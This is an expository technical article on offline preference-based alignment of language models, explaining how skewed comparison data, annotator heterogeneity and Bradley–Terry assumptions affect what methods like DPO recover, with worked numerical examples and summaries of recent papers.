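# Recovering the true human preference distribution from skewed samples in offline alignment

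## Offline alignment and the problem of skewed samples

Offline alignment is a family of methods that train a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons between responses. Annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and mark the one they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones and less likely to give answers like the rejected ones. Developers apply these methods to a model that already writes fluently, to bring its behaviour closer to what people want.

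The comparisons are usually a skewed sample of the judgements people would give if everyone could be asked about everything. The model or person writing the responses produces some kinds far more often than others, and the annotators are whichever people the developer hired or whichever customers clicked. *Sampling skew* is a mismatch between the way prompts, responses, pairs or annotators entered the data and the distribution one wants to learn about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the harm with an invented company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. They answer honestly, but most are well off and have little use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns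 to offer less of this information, and poorer students lose advice they depend on.

The difficulty is to work back from data like these to the preferences of the whole population, with no chance to collect better data.

### How a preference dataset comes about

Each comparison starts with a prompt, x. A model independently generates two responses, y and y′, and one person says which is better. The responses come from the *sampling distribution*, μ. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) call μ the behaviour policy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. "Policy" is the usual term for a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.

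The dataset records the prompt, the winning response and the losing response, but not how strongly the person preferred the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that developers also pool the judgments anonymously, so the annotator's identity affects the labels but the model is not given it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the model to be trained writes both responses, so the developer knows μ and can sample from it again. But human judgments cost money, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. In those datasets, μ is some other model, which may no longer be available.

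The goal is to recover the *preference table* P from the judgments. For a given prompt, P holds, for each pair of responses, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the first to the second. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) interpret preference probabilities this way in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues state explicitly that the randomness comes from the choice of person. If the entry for y against y′ is 0.6, then 60% of people prefer y to y′, and a single judgment favors y with probability 0.6. The probabilities for the two directions of a comparison sum to one, so the entry for a response against itself is 1/2. Averages over the table need this entry whenever the same response can appear on both sides of a comparison.

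P fixes how a comparison tends to come out, and μ fixes how often anyone makes it. If 1,000 people compare two responses and 600 choose the first, the estimate is 0.6. If ten people do so and six choose the first, the estimate is still 0.6, only much shakier, and if μ never produces one of the two responses there is no estimate at all. On this picture a skewed μ is a nuisance more than a danger: some entries get noisy, but nothing pushes them in a particular direction. (Skew among the annotators is another matter, since it changes the entries themselves.)

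Each prompt has far too many possible responses for anyone to estimate the preference between every pair separately. Training therefore has to assume some structure that carries over from the pairs people judged to the pairs they did not, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each response a score r and sets the probability of preferring y to y′ to the logistic function of the difference in scores:

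$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. The model is useful because it needs far fewer numbers. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and the model replaces a probability for each pair with a score for each response.

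The model places a strong constraint on the table of pairwise preferences, because odds must multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at odds of two to one, and B to C at three to one, they must prefer A to C at six to one. The preferences of a group of people need not follow this rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons come from many sources, including AI labelling systems, and that these sources need not work from underlying scores. They therefore start from the data and ask when the model fits. If no choice of scores can reproduce the table, the model is *misspecified*, and more data will not help.

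Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to train a model from comparisons, first fits the scores with a separate reward model and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the language model close to the *reference policy* π_ref, the model before alignment. Training maximises the expected reward minus this penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref.

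Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the best policy under this penalty has a known form:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are β times the log-probability ratios between the trained model and the reference policy. Writing s(x,y) = β log π(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) for such a score, DPO minimises

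$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(1 + e^{\,s(x_i,\,l_i)\,-\,s(x_i,\,w_i)}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the N records of the dataset, and w_i is the winner and l_i the loser in record i.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, and that the reference policy gives both the same probability. With unlimited judgments, the loss is lowest when the first response's score exceeds the second's by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. At β = 1, the trained model then gives the first response 1.5 times the probability of the second. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. A 60:40 split among people can therefore become a nearly unanimous preference in the model. Recovering the original 60% from the model requires knowing β and π_ref.

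Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses the same gap between log-probability ratios as DPO but does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls the gap towards a fixed target, penalising values above the target as well as below it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places both methods in one family of losses that differ only in the function applied to the gap.

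Tang and colleagues call the family *offline* because its data are not collected interactively with the model in training. In a dueling bandit problem, the setting of *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015), the learner picks which two options to compare next, so it can request more comparisons where its estimates are weak. An offline method cannot request comparisons missing from its data, even if training pushes the model towards responses unlike any that annotators judged. RLHF does generate new responses during training, though a reward model scores them rather than a person.

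Rafailov and colleagues already had to deal with one consequence of reusing old data. DPO's reference policy should be μ, the model that wrote the responses. When they could not get that model, they trained a substitute on the winning responses alone. They claim only that this "helps mitigate" the mismatch, which seems right, because μ produced the losing responses too.

### The question, as it arose for collaborative dialogue

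Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*. They wanted a language model that follows a group working on a shared task and, when members hold conflicting beliefs that could make the task fail, prompts them to stop and re-examine the evidence. They call such a remark a friction intervention. They sought to train this agent with the convenience of offline methods and still "reconstruct the true underlying preference distribution while still being robust to the data skew" introduced by sampling, the step that decides which candidate remarks reach an annotator.

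Useful interventions are rare in real dialogues. DeliData, a collection of 500 group discussions of a logic puzzle, averages 3.46 per group, and the ten groups of the Weights Task, in which three people work out how much coloured blocks weigh, have about four each. A large model can generate more examples, but these carry the generator's biases, such as towards length or a certain register.

Interventions are only relatively rare, since an average of 3.46 per group across 500 groups makes about 1,730 among DeliData's 17,110 utterances, or about one in ten. The interventions that are missing pose a more serious problem. Nath and colleagues note that people may stay silent because they have not noticed that they disagree, or because they think the disagreement is harmless, and a language model cannot determine which from the transcript. The recorded interventions are therefore a poor guide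 to when speaking up would have helped, and a longer transcript of the same kind would not fix that.

Nath and colleagues criticize existing offline methods because DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model and IPO, which does not, needs an unbiased μ. They propose a two-player training objective instead. The problem of recovering preferences from skewed samples has little to do with dialogue, though, and three responses to a single prompt are enough to illustrate it.

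### Three responses and two winners

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and we know the whole population's preferences exactly. Response 1 beats responses 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.9. The reverse probabilities follow because the two probabilities for each pair sum to one.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | average of the row |
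|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| Response 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.600 |
| Response 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

In one such population, 50% of people rank the responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, 10% rank them 1, 3, 2, and 40% rank them 2, 3, 1. Each person's preferences are consistent. Response 1 is the favourite of 60% and the last choice of everyone else, while 90% put response 2 first or second.

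The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this table. Response 1 beats response 2 at odds of 1.5 to one, and response 2 beats response 3 at nine to one. Under the model these odds multiply, so response 1 would have to beat response 3 at 13.5 to one, a probability of 0.93, but the table has 0.6.

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that wins a majority against every other response. Here it is response 1, which wins 60% against each rival. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Jamieson and colleagues found none in one of their datasets, which consisted of web search results.

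The *Borda score* of a response is its average probability of beating an opponent drawn from the sampling distribution:

$$B(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

If μ produces the three responses equally often, each opponent has weight 1/3 and the score is the plain average of the row. Response 1 gets (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567, response 2 gets (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.600, and response 3 gets (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.333. Some writers, including Jamieson and colleagues, leave out the comparison of a response with itself, which changes the scores to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25 but not their order.

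Response 2 leads even though a majority prefers response 1 to it, because it loses narrowly to response 1 but beats response 3 by a much wider margin than response 1 does. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes this pattern and gives a condition that rules it out, called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. Response 1 would then have to beat response 3 with probability at least 0.9. Every Bradley–Terry table meets this condition, so the response that leads can differ from the one that beats every other response only where the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

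It is not obvious which response should win. Jamieson and colleagues favor the Borda winner and give a strong example. Of several T-shirt designs, one beats each of the others with probability 0.51, while a second beats the first with probability 0.49 and beats all the rest every time. They add that a small estimation error can hide a Condorcet winner whose probabilities are so close to one half. Both points are somewhat weaker at 0.6, where the majority is larger and harder to mistake. They also concede that in a direct choice between the two designs, people pick the Condorcet winner.

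Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators compare uniformly random pairs, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses in the order of their Borda scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats the common RLHF objectives as Borda-type voting rules, which can fail to select a Condorcet winner. Suppose DPO is trained on unlimited judgments from the whole population in the three-response table, with every pair equally common and a reference policy that favours none of the responses. It then makes response 2 the most probable answer, although 60% of people prefer response 1. This result favours the minority, whereas Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO often skews a model towards the majority at the expense of minorities because it treats annotators as if they all had the same preferences.

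## What "the true preference distribution" can mean

The "true preference distribution" that Nath and colleagues hope to reconstruct could be the preference table, the mix of individual preferences behind the table, or a distribution over the responses a model should give. Authors use nearly the same words for all three. The difference matters because even unlimited anonymous comparisons with no sampling skew reveal only the table.

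### The table, the mix and the answers

The preference table gives only percentages for pairs. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that most of the methods they survey use only this table as input. (Social choice theory studies mathematically how a group turns individual preferences into a collective decision.) Munos and colleagues and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also work from the table. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use it too, to train language models to judge pairs of responses. They want a judge to report, for example, that 80% of people prefer response B, whereas the usual automated judge reports only that B is better. Nath and colleagues probably mean the table too, since they object to DPO for modelling it with Bradley–Terry.

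The mix of individual preferences lists the kinds of people in a population and the share of each. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it by giving every possible ranking of the responses a share of the population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each type of person by the scores they give the responses, so its mix also includes how strongly people feel. The college-admissions chatbot failed because pooling the students' judgments hid this mix.

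A distribution over responses gives the probability with which a model should produce each one. Kim and colleagues mention work on "distributional pluralism", which aims for models whose outputs follow the distribution of views in a population. The simplest version produces each response as often as people rank it first. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it amounts to picking a person at random and producing their favourite response.

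Other rules give quite different answers from the same preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses. Random dictatorship gives that response 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that RLHF without its penalty would give it every time, and so would Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats. Both would do so however small the majority. DPO's answer depends on β. Each answer reflects a decision about how to handle a 60:40 split, so none is wrong as an estimate. Someone has to choose a rule before it makes sense to ask whether a method recovers the right distribution over responses.

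### Different populations, one table

The table gives the first-choice shares directly when there are two responses, but not when there are three. The populations below all produce the table of the running example, in which response 1 beats each rival with probability 0.6 and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.9. Population C is the one that originally accompanied the example.

| Ranking, best to worst | Population A | Population B | Population C |
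|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **First choices for 1 / 2 / 3** | 60 / 30 / 10 | 50 / 40 / 10 | 60 / 40 / 0 |

In population B, for instance, 60% of people prefer response 1 to response 2: the 50% who rank the responses 1, 2, 3 and the 10% who rank them 3, 1, 2.

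The table shows that 10% of people rank response 3 above response 2, but not where those people rank response 1, and this is the only source of ambiguity. They rank it last in A, in the middle in B and first in C, and the shares of the other rankings change so that the percentages still match the table. Solving for the shares of all six possible rankings shows that every population that produces this table is a blend of A, B and C.

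The Condorcet winner and the Borda scores depend only on the table, so in all three populations response 1 is the Condorcet winner and response 2 has the highest Borda score. But the number of people who get their last choice under a given policy depends on the population. A model that always gives response 1 leaves 40% of people with their last choice in A and C, and 30% in B. A model that always gives response 2 leaves nobody with their last choice in A, and 10% in B and C. Someone who wanted to avoid giving anyone their last choice would need to know which population they had, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help them find out.

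Kim and colleagues give a starker example. In their table, response 1 beats response 2, response 1 beats response 3, and response 2 beats response 3, each with probability 2/3. One population with this table splits its first choices evenly among the three responses. In another, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and one third rank them 3, 2, 1, so response 2 is nobody's favourite. No method that uses only the table can therefore implement random dictatorship, because it would have to give different answers to the same input.

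The problem grows quickly with the number of responses. Three responses have six possible rankings and three pairs, while ten have about 3.6 million rankings and only 45 pairs.

### Mild and strong preferences can look the same

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose each person chooses y over y′ with a probability that depends on the gap between their own scores for the two, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In one population, everyone has a gap of 0.405 and picks y 60% of the time. In another, 75% of people have a gap of 1.386 and pick y 80% of the time, while the other 25% have a gap of −7 and pick y less than once in a thousand tries. The second population also picks y 60% of the time overall, but its average gap is −0.71, so y′ has the higher average score there, whereas y does in the first population.

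Shirali and colleagues write the population's entry in the table as

$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma\big(r_u(y) - r_u(y')\big)\big],$$

where u is a randomly drawn type of person and r_u is that type's score. The logistic function flattens large gaps before the averaging happens, so a minority's intense dislike barely counts for more than a firm "no". They prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal which responses have the higher average score. The proof needs only two responses, two types of people and choice probabilities that vary continuously with the gap.

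Shirali and colleagues expand the formula around the average gap and find that DPO's leading error depends on the variance of the gap, meaning how widely it differs from person to person. In the two populations above, the variance is zero and about 13. Even a small correction to DPO would therefore require an estimate of this variance. They prove that, without information about annotators, no M-estimator of the variance is *consistent*, where a consistent estimate closes in on the true value as the data grow. An *M-estimator* is a method that picks the parameters that minimise an average loss over the records in a dataset. Maximum likelihood and DPO are both M-estimators, so the result covers most methods used in practice.

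How much this matters depends on whether the average score is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural one. The data fit many different sets of individual scores, and under weak conditions only a weighted sum of people's scores ranks the responses the same way for all of these sets. Equal weights then seem the fairest choice. But averaging also assumes that seven points of dislike count the same for everyone, and they concede that in some settings it is doubtful that a reward function exists at all. Halpern and colleagues describe how standard training instead treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. If that were true, there would be no mix to recover, and the table would be enough. That is hard to believe in the Pell Grant example, where students disagree because they need different things.

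### How far the table narrows the mix

The table still rules out a lot. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each of its rivals, so the share of people who rank it first cannot exceed its worst result in the table. Kim and colleagues write this ceiling as

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

In the running example, the ceilings are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Because first-choice shares sum to one, at least 50% of people must rank response 1 first and at least 30% must rank response 2 first. Populations A, B and C sit at the three corners of the region these limits allow, so every set of shares in the region is possible. In general, the ceilings can also allow shares that are impossible, because they don't account for the assumption that each person has a consistent ranking.

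Kim and colleagues then give each response a probability proportional to its ceiling:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

For the example, this means dividing 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 by 1.1, which gives 0.545, 0.364 and 0.091. If population A is the real one, the people who favour response 1 make up 60% of it and see their favourite 54.5% of the time, which is 0.91 of their share. Those who favour response 3 also get 0.91 of their share, and those who favour response 2 get more than theirs. The lowest ratio is also 0.91 in B and C. In general, the method guarantees every group at least 1/Σu of its share, which here is 1/1.1. No other method could guarantee more from this table, because each ceiling is the true share in at least one of the three populations and a policy has to allow for all three.

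Other tables are much less informative. If every pair splits 50:50, nothing distinguishes the K responses, and the safest policy gives each a probability of 1/K. But half the population might rank the first response at the top while the other half rank it last. The half that prefers it makes up 1/2 of the population, so a probability of 1/K is only 2/K of its share. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that no method can guarantee more than 2/K for every population. Their own method always reaches this limit because the ceilings of all K responses add up to at most K/2. This bound holds because the ceilings of any two responses y and y′ cannot exceed P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y), which add up to one.

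A guarantee of 2/K, where K is the number of possible responses, is weak for a language model with thousands of them. In simulated populations with 20 responses, where people's rankings varied around a common one, the guarantee averaged 0.34, compared with a worst case of 0.1.

The proportional method is also harder to manipulate than the Borda rule. Under the Borda rule, the 60% of population A who rank the responses 1, 2, 3 could claim to rank them 1, 3, 2. Response 2 would then beat response 3 only 30% of the time, and response 1 would become the Borda winner. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises the ceiling of response 3 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of response 1 from 0.55 to 0.46. Some lies still work. In population B, the 40% who favour response 2 could raise its probability from 0.364 to 0.40 by all ranking response 1 last. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with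 a share w of the population can never raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2.

No rule can be proportional and always pick the Condorcet winner, because always picking the winner gives the losing side of a 60:40 split nothing. Kim and colleagues add a setting that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest ceilings, and at its extreme the model always gives response 1 in the running example. They tested their method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, drawing 100,000 comparisons at a time. The films chosen by RLHF and Nash learning beat a randomly chosen film about 78% and 77% of the time, but both methods left at least one group with nothing. The proportional method's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, and its worst-off group got 0.49 of its share.

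The experiments with language models are less convincing. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the simulated preferences of 1,000 people among ten colours. The worst-off group got 0.09 of its share, compared with zero under DPO. The exact method guarantees at least 0.2 with ten responses, so estimation and fine-tuning must have caused the shortfall. They also ran a test on 52,000 general instructions, with two simulated groups split 80:20. The worst-off group got 0.14 of its share when the groups differed in expertise (0.13 under DPO) and 0.50 when they differed in style (0.38 under DPO), although the table in principle allows perfect proportionality with only two groups. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to measurement, because another language model had to classify which group each answer suited.

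### Linking answers from the same person

The most direct remedy is to record which answers came from the same person. If each person in the running example compares response 1 with each of the other two responses, the share who prefer it both times is the share who rank it first. That share is 60% in populations A and C and 50% in B, a difference that neither comparison could reveal on its own.

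Linked answers also reveal strength of feeling. In the population where everyone picks y 60% of the time, a person making the choice twice independently would pick y both times with probability 0.36. In the population where a quarter detest y, the probability is 0.48, because the same people tend to choose y both times. Shirali and colleagues use this idea to estimate the variance that cannot be seen in anonymous data. People would remember a repeated question, but the method does not need exact repeats. It trains a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person to predict how repeated answers would come out.

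The correction to DPO is approximate and works best when people do not differ too much. For the population with the detesting quarter, the formula estimates a variance of about 2.5, but the true value is 13. In a small simulation with three types of people and 40 possible responses, DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the highest average scores lay on either side. The corrected version moved towards those two peaks, and did better still when Shirali and colleagues made the correction stronger than their theory recommends.

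Suppose instead that someone from every type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then find the policy with the best average score by training only on the unanimous records, provided that each type follows Bradley–Terry and all types are equally common. Given that everyone agrees, the odds that they agree on y are the product of the individual odds, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of everyone's score gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap. This method wastes considerable information, because the mix of types matters most on the contested pairs it discards. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard the contested records. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids the waste, but requires training and storing all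 those models.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-records method by fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations labeled by three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The scores implied by the trained model agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, up from 67.4% for ordinary DPO. They built the training set by redrawing the three types' votes on each pair until all three matched, so the gain is modest for a method that used at least three votes per record where ordinary DPO used one.

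### Collecting several votes on each pair

Asking ten different people about the same pair reveals only the disagreement already in the table. Each person's vote is a draw with the same 60% chance of favoring y, whether everyone mildly prefers y or a quarter of people detest it. More votes make the entry more accurate but don't reveal the mix of preferences behind it.

A more accurate table is still useful. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before training, which discards the percentages and changes the rule to one that ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the running example, response 1 wins both of its contests, so it would replace response 2 at the top.

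Li and colleagues trained automated judges to predict the percentages. They compared two ways to allocate 50,000 votes. The first used ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to state the share who preferred B. The second used one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and trained the judge by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − v)², where p is the judge's stated probability that a person prefers B and v is 1 if the voter did and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is highest when p equals the true share. If 60% of people prefer B, the average reward is 0.76 for stating 0.6 and 0.60 for stating 1. The judge can therefore learn percentages from single votes across many similar pairs.

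The single votes worked better. For judges built on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the average squared error was 0.076 with single votes and 0.097 with ten votes per pair. An untrained judge that stated its confidence scored 0.126. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spread over many pairs. This seems plausible, but they also changed the training method, so either change could explain the difference. Rescaling an untrained judge's confidence by a single number takes much less compute, and it reached 0.084, better than training on ten votes per pair.

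Even the best of these judges was typically off by about 28 percentage points, and chance variation in the ten-vote test shares explains only a small part of that error. The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google language model, playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned the preference table of a simulated population. What they learned carried over to people to some extent. On PandaLM, a dataset with human labels, the Gemma judge agreed with the annotators 73% of the time, more than GPT-4 did.

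### Timing the answers

People tend to decide faster when they care more, so the quarter of the population who detest y would reject it almost at once, while the others would hesitate. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average strength of preference from anonymous data, even if each person makes only one choice.

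The drift-diffusion model is a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. Evidence builds up with random jitter, drifting towards one option at a rate v equal to the difference in how much the person values the two. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at b or −b. If we ignore how long the choice takes, the probability of picking the first option is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model again. The response time distinguishes a fast drift from a slow one.

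Echenique and colleagues estimate the average drift as

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i),$$

where z_i is +1 or −1 depending on which option person i chose, t_i is the time they took and w_b is a weight. For very quick answers the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, so halving the time roughly doubles the influence of the vote. They prove that this weight is the only smooth one that gives the right average for every mix of people. The boundary b is unknown, but they show how to estimate it from the pattern of response times and that the whole procedure is consistent.

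In simulations, the timing method's error kept falling as data was added, while the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off. The real-data test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them to get a target. They then hid the identities and tried to recover the direction of that average. With 5,000 choices, the timing method came within about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 for Bradley–Terry. Both are close, so the result is better evidence that response times carry useful information than that ignoring them does much harm.

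The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so a habitually quick person seems to have strong feelings and a cautious person seems indifferent. It needs this assumption to compare strength of feeling between people, because choices alone don't allow that comparison. Response times are also harder to interpret in language-model data, because annotators must read two long answers before deciding. This is much less of a problem for choices between sums of money. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but developers do not usually record response times, so nobody can apply the method to the standard datasets. The method also recovers only the average, which would not distinguish the first-choice shares of populations A and B.

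### Knowing the users, and having varied ones

If a developer knows who made each comparison, it can try to learn each person's preferences and tailor the model's answers to that person. This personalised approach needs no rule for combining different people's preferences. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) cites studies in which personalisation beats a single shared model and others in which the shared model does as well or better, and examines theoretically when personalisation should work.

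Kang assumes that all users judge responses by the same hidden features, such as length or formality, and differ only in the weight they give to each. The system has to learn both the features and the weights. If no user cares about formality, the system cannot learn from their comparisons how formal a response is. Kang therefore requires that the users' weights together cover every feature that could change which response is best for someone. Weights that vary in every direction are enough, because any error about the features would then show up in somebody's choices.

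When the condition holds, the total error of a simple learner that keeps collecting comparisons stays bounded, however long it runs. When the condition fails, total error grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. Both results also assume that each user's best response beats the runner-up by a clear margin. In a simulation with ten users whose weights met the condition, nearly all the errors came early in a run of 400,000 rounds. Kang did not test the theory on human judgments or on a language model.

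For a fixed dataset, Kang shows that the expected error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The abstract attributes this to user diversity too, but the theorem requires only the clear margin and some technical conditions on the features. It needs no explicit diversity condition partly because it assumes very favourable data. Every comparison carries the user's identity, and the reference policy generated all the responses, so the responses people judged come from the same distribution as those of the starting model.

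## Kinds of skew and meanings of robustness

Few real datasets are as favourable as the one Kang assumes. Their comparisons come from whatever models and annotators were available to the developer, and the resulting skew can change how often a comparison appears, change the win probability it shows, or leave that probability unknown because nobody made the comparison. A training method can compensate for uneven frequencies by itself, but correcting a wrong probability or filling in a missing one requires information from outside the comparisons.

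### Frequencies, probabilities and gaps

Comparing some pairs more often than others makes the table's entries unequally precise but does not bias them. The same is true when a dataset has too many coding prompts or too many answers from one model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) calls a dataset "representative" if each pair's recorded share of wins equals the share in the population. This definition ignores how often each pair is compared, so a representative dataset can consist mostly of paraphrases of one answer.

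Uneven frequencies distort methods that average over opponents, such as the Borda score. Response 2 has the highest Borda score when μ produces the three responses equally often. If the pool gains two paraphrases of response 1 that people treat exactly like the original, and μ draws evenly from the five candidates, the answer in response 1 has a total weight of 0.6, and responses 2 and 3 have 0.2 each. Response 1 then scores 0.54 and response 2 scores 0.52, so response 1 takes the lead even though people's preferences are unchanged.

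Unrepresentative annotators, label errors and filtering by outcome alter the probabilities themselves. Random label errors are the mildest of these. If each vote has a chance ε of entering the data the wrong way round, a true entry P appears as

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.1, an entry of 0.6 appears as 0.58. Such errors move every entry towards one half, but they reverse a majority only if more than half the votes are wrong. Errors that favour one side, such as tired annotators always picking the longer answer, can reverse a majority with fewer wrong votes.

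Filtering by outcome tends to push entries away from one half. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five ratings of each pair, including the strength of the preference, and kept the three that agreed most. If even those three were far apart, it dropped the pair. A simplified version without strengths shows the effect. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must agree, so the three votes kept are always unanimous. If 60% of the population prefers the first response, the kept votes favor it 68% of the time, so an entry of 0.6 becomes 0.68. An entry of 0.9 becomes 0.99. Wang and colleagues report agreement between annotators of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute part of it to the filtering.

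A missing comparison leaves a range of possible values for its entry. Suppose nobody compares responses 1 and 3, but the other two entries are known exactly. Anyone who ranks 3 above 1 must also rank 3 above 2 or 2 above 1. At most 10% of people rank 3 above 2 and at most 40% rank 2 above 1, so response 1 beats response 3 with a probability between 0.5 and 1. Every value in that range fits some population with consistent rankings. A Bradley–Terry model would fill the gap with 0.93, but the true entry is 0.6. Coverage concerns whether a model's assumptions can fill such gaps correctly.

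In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) also treat differences between users and gaps in the data as separate problems. They pool the comparisons of users with similar tastes. Where the pooled data contain little about some aspect of a user's taste, they ask that user for a few extra comparisons chosen to fill the gap. In their theory, one such comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones, where d is the number of features that describe a person's taste.

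### A sample that reverses the majority

Take a population made up of two equal groups. In one group 90% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and in the other 30% do. The true entry is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6.$$

Now suppose that only 20% of the annotators come from the group that likes y₁. The data show

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42,$$

and y₂ appears to be the majority's choice. More votes from the same mixture of annotators would only make the wrong figure more precise. In general, if a share w of the annotators comes from the group that likes y₁, the data show 0.3 + 0.6w, so the majority reverses whenever that share falls below a third.

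No weighting of pairs can correct this. Counting every comparison of y₁ with y₂ ten times multiplies both responses' wins by ten, so y₁'s win rate stays at 42%. Giving extra weight to the records that y₁ won could raise the rate to 60%, but other weights could produce any other rate, and choosing the right weight requires already knowing the true rate.

If the developer knows each annotator's group and each group's share of the population, they can easily correct the skew by weighting the votes. Each vote from the under-represented group gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each vote from the other group gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted share is then 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.6. The estimate is modestly less precise, since 1,000 votes weighted in this way are about as informative as 840 votes split evenly between the groups.

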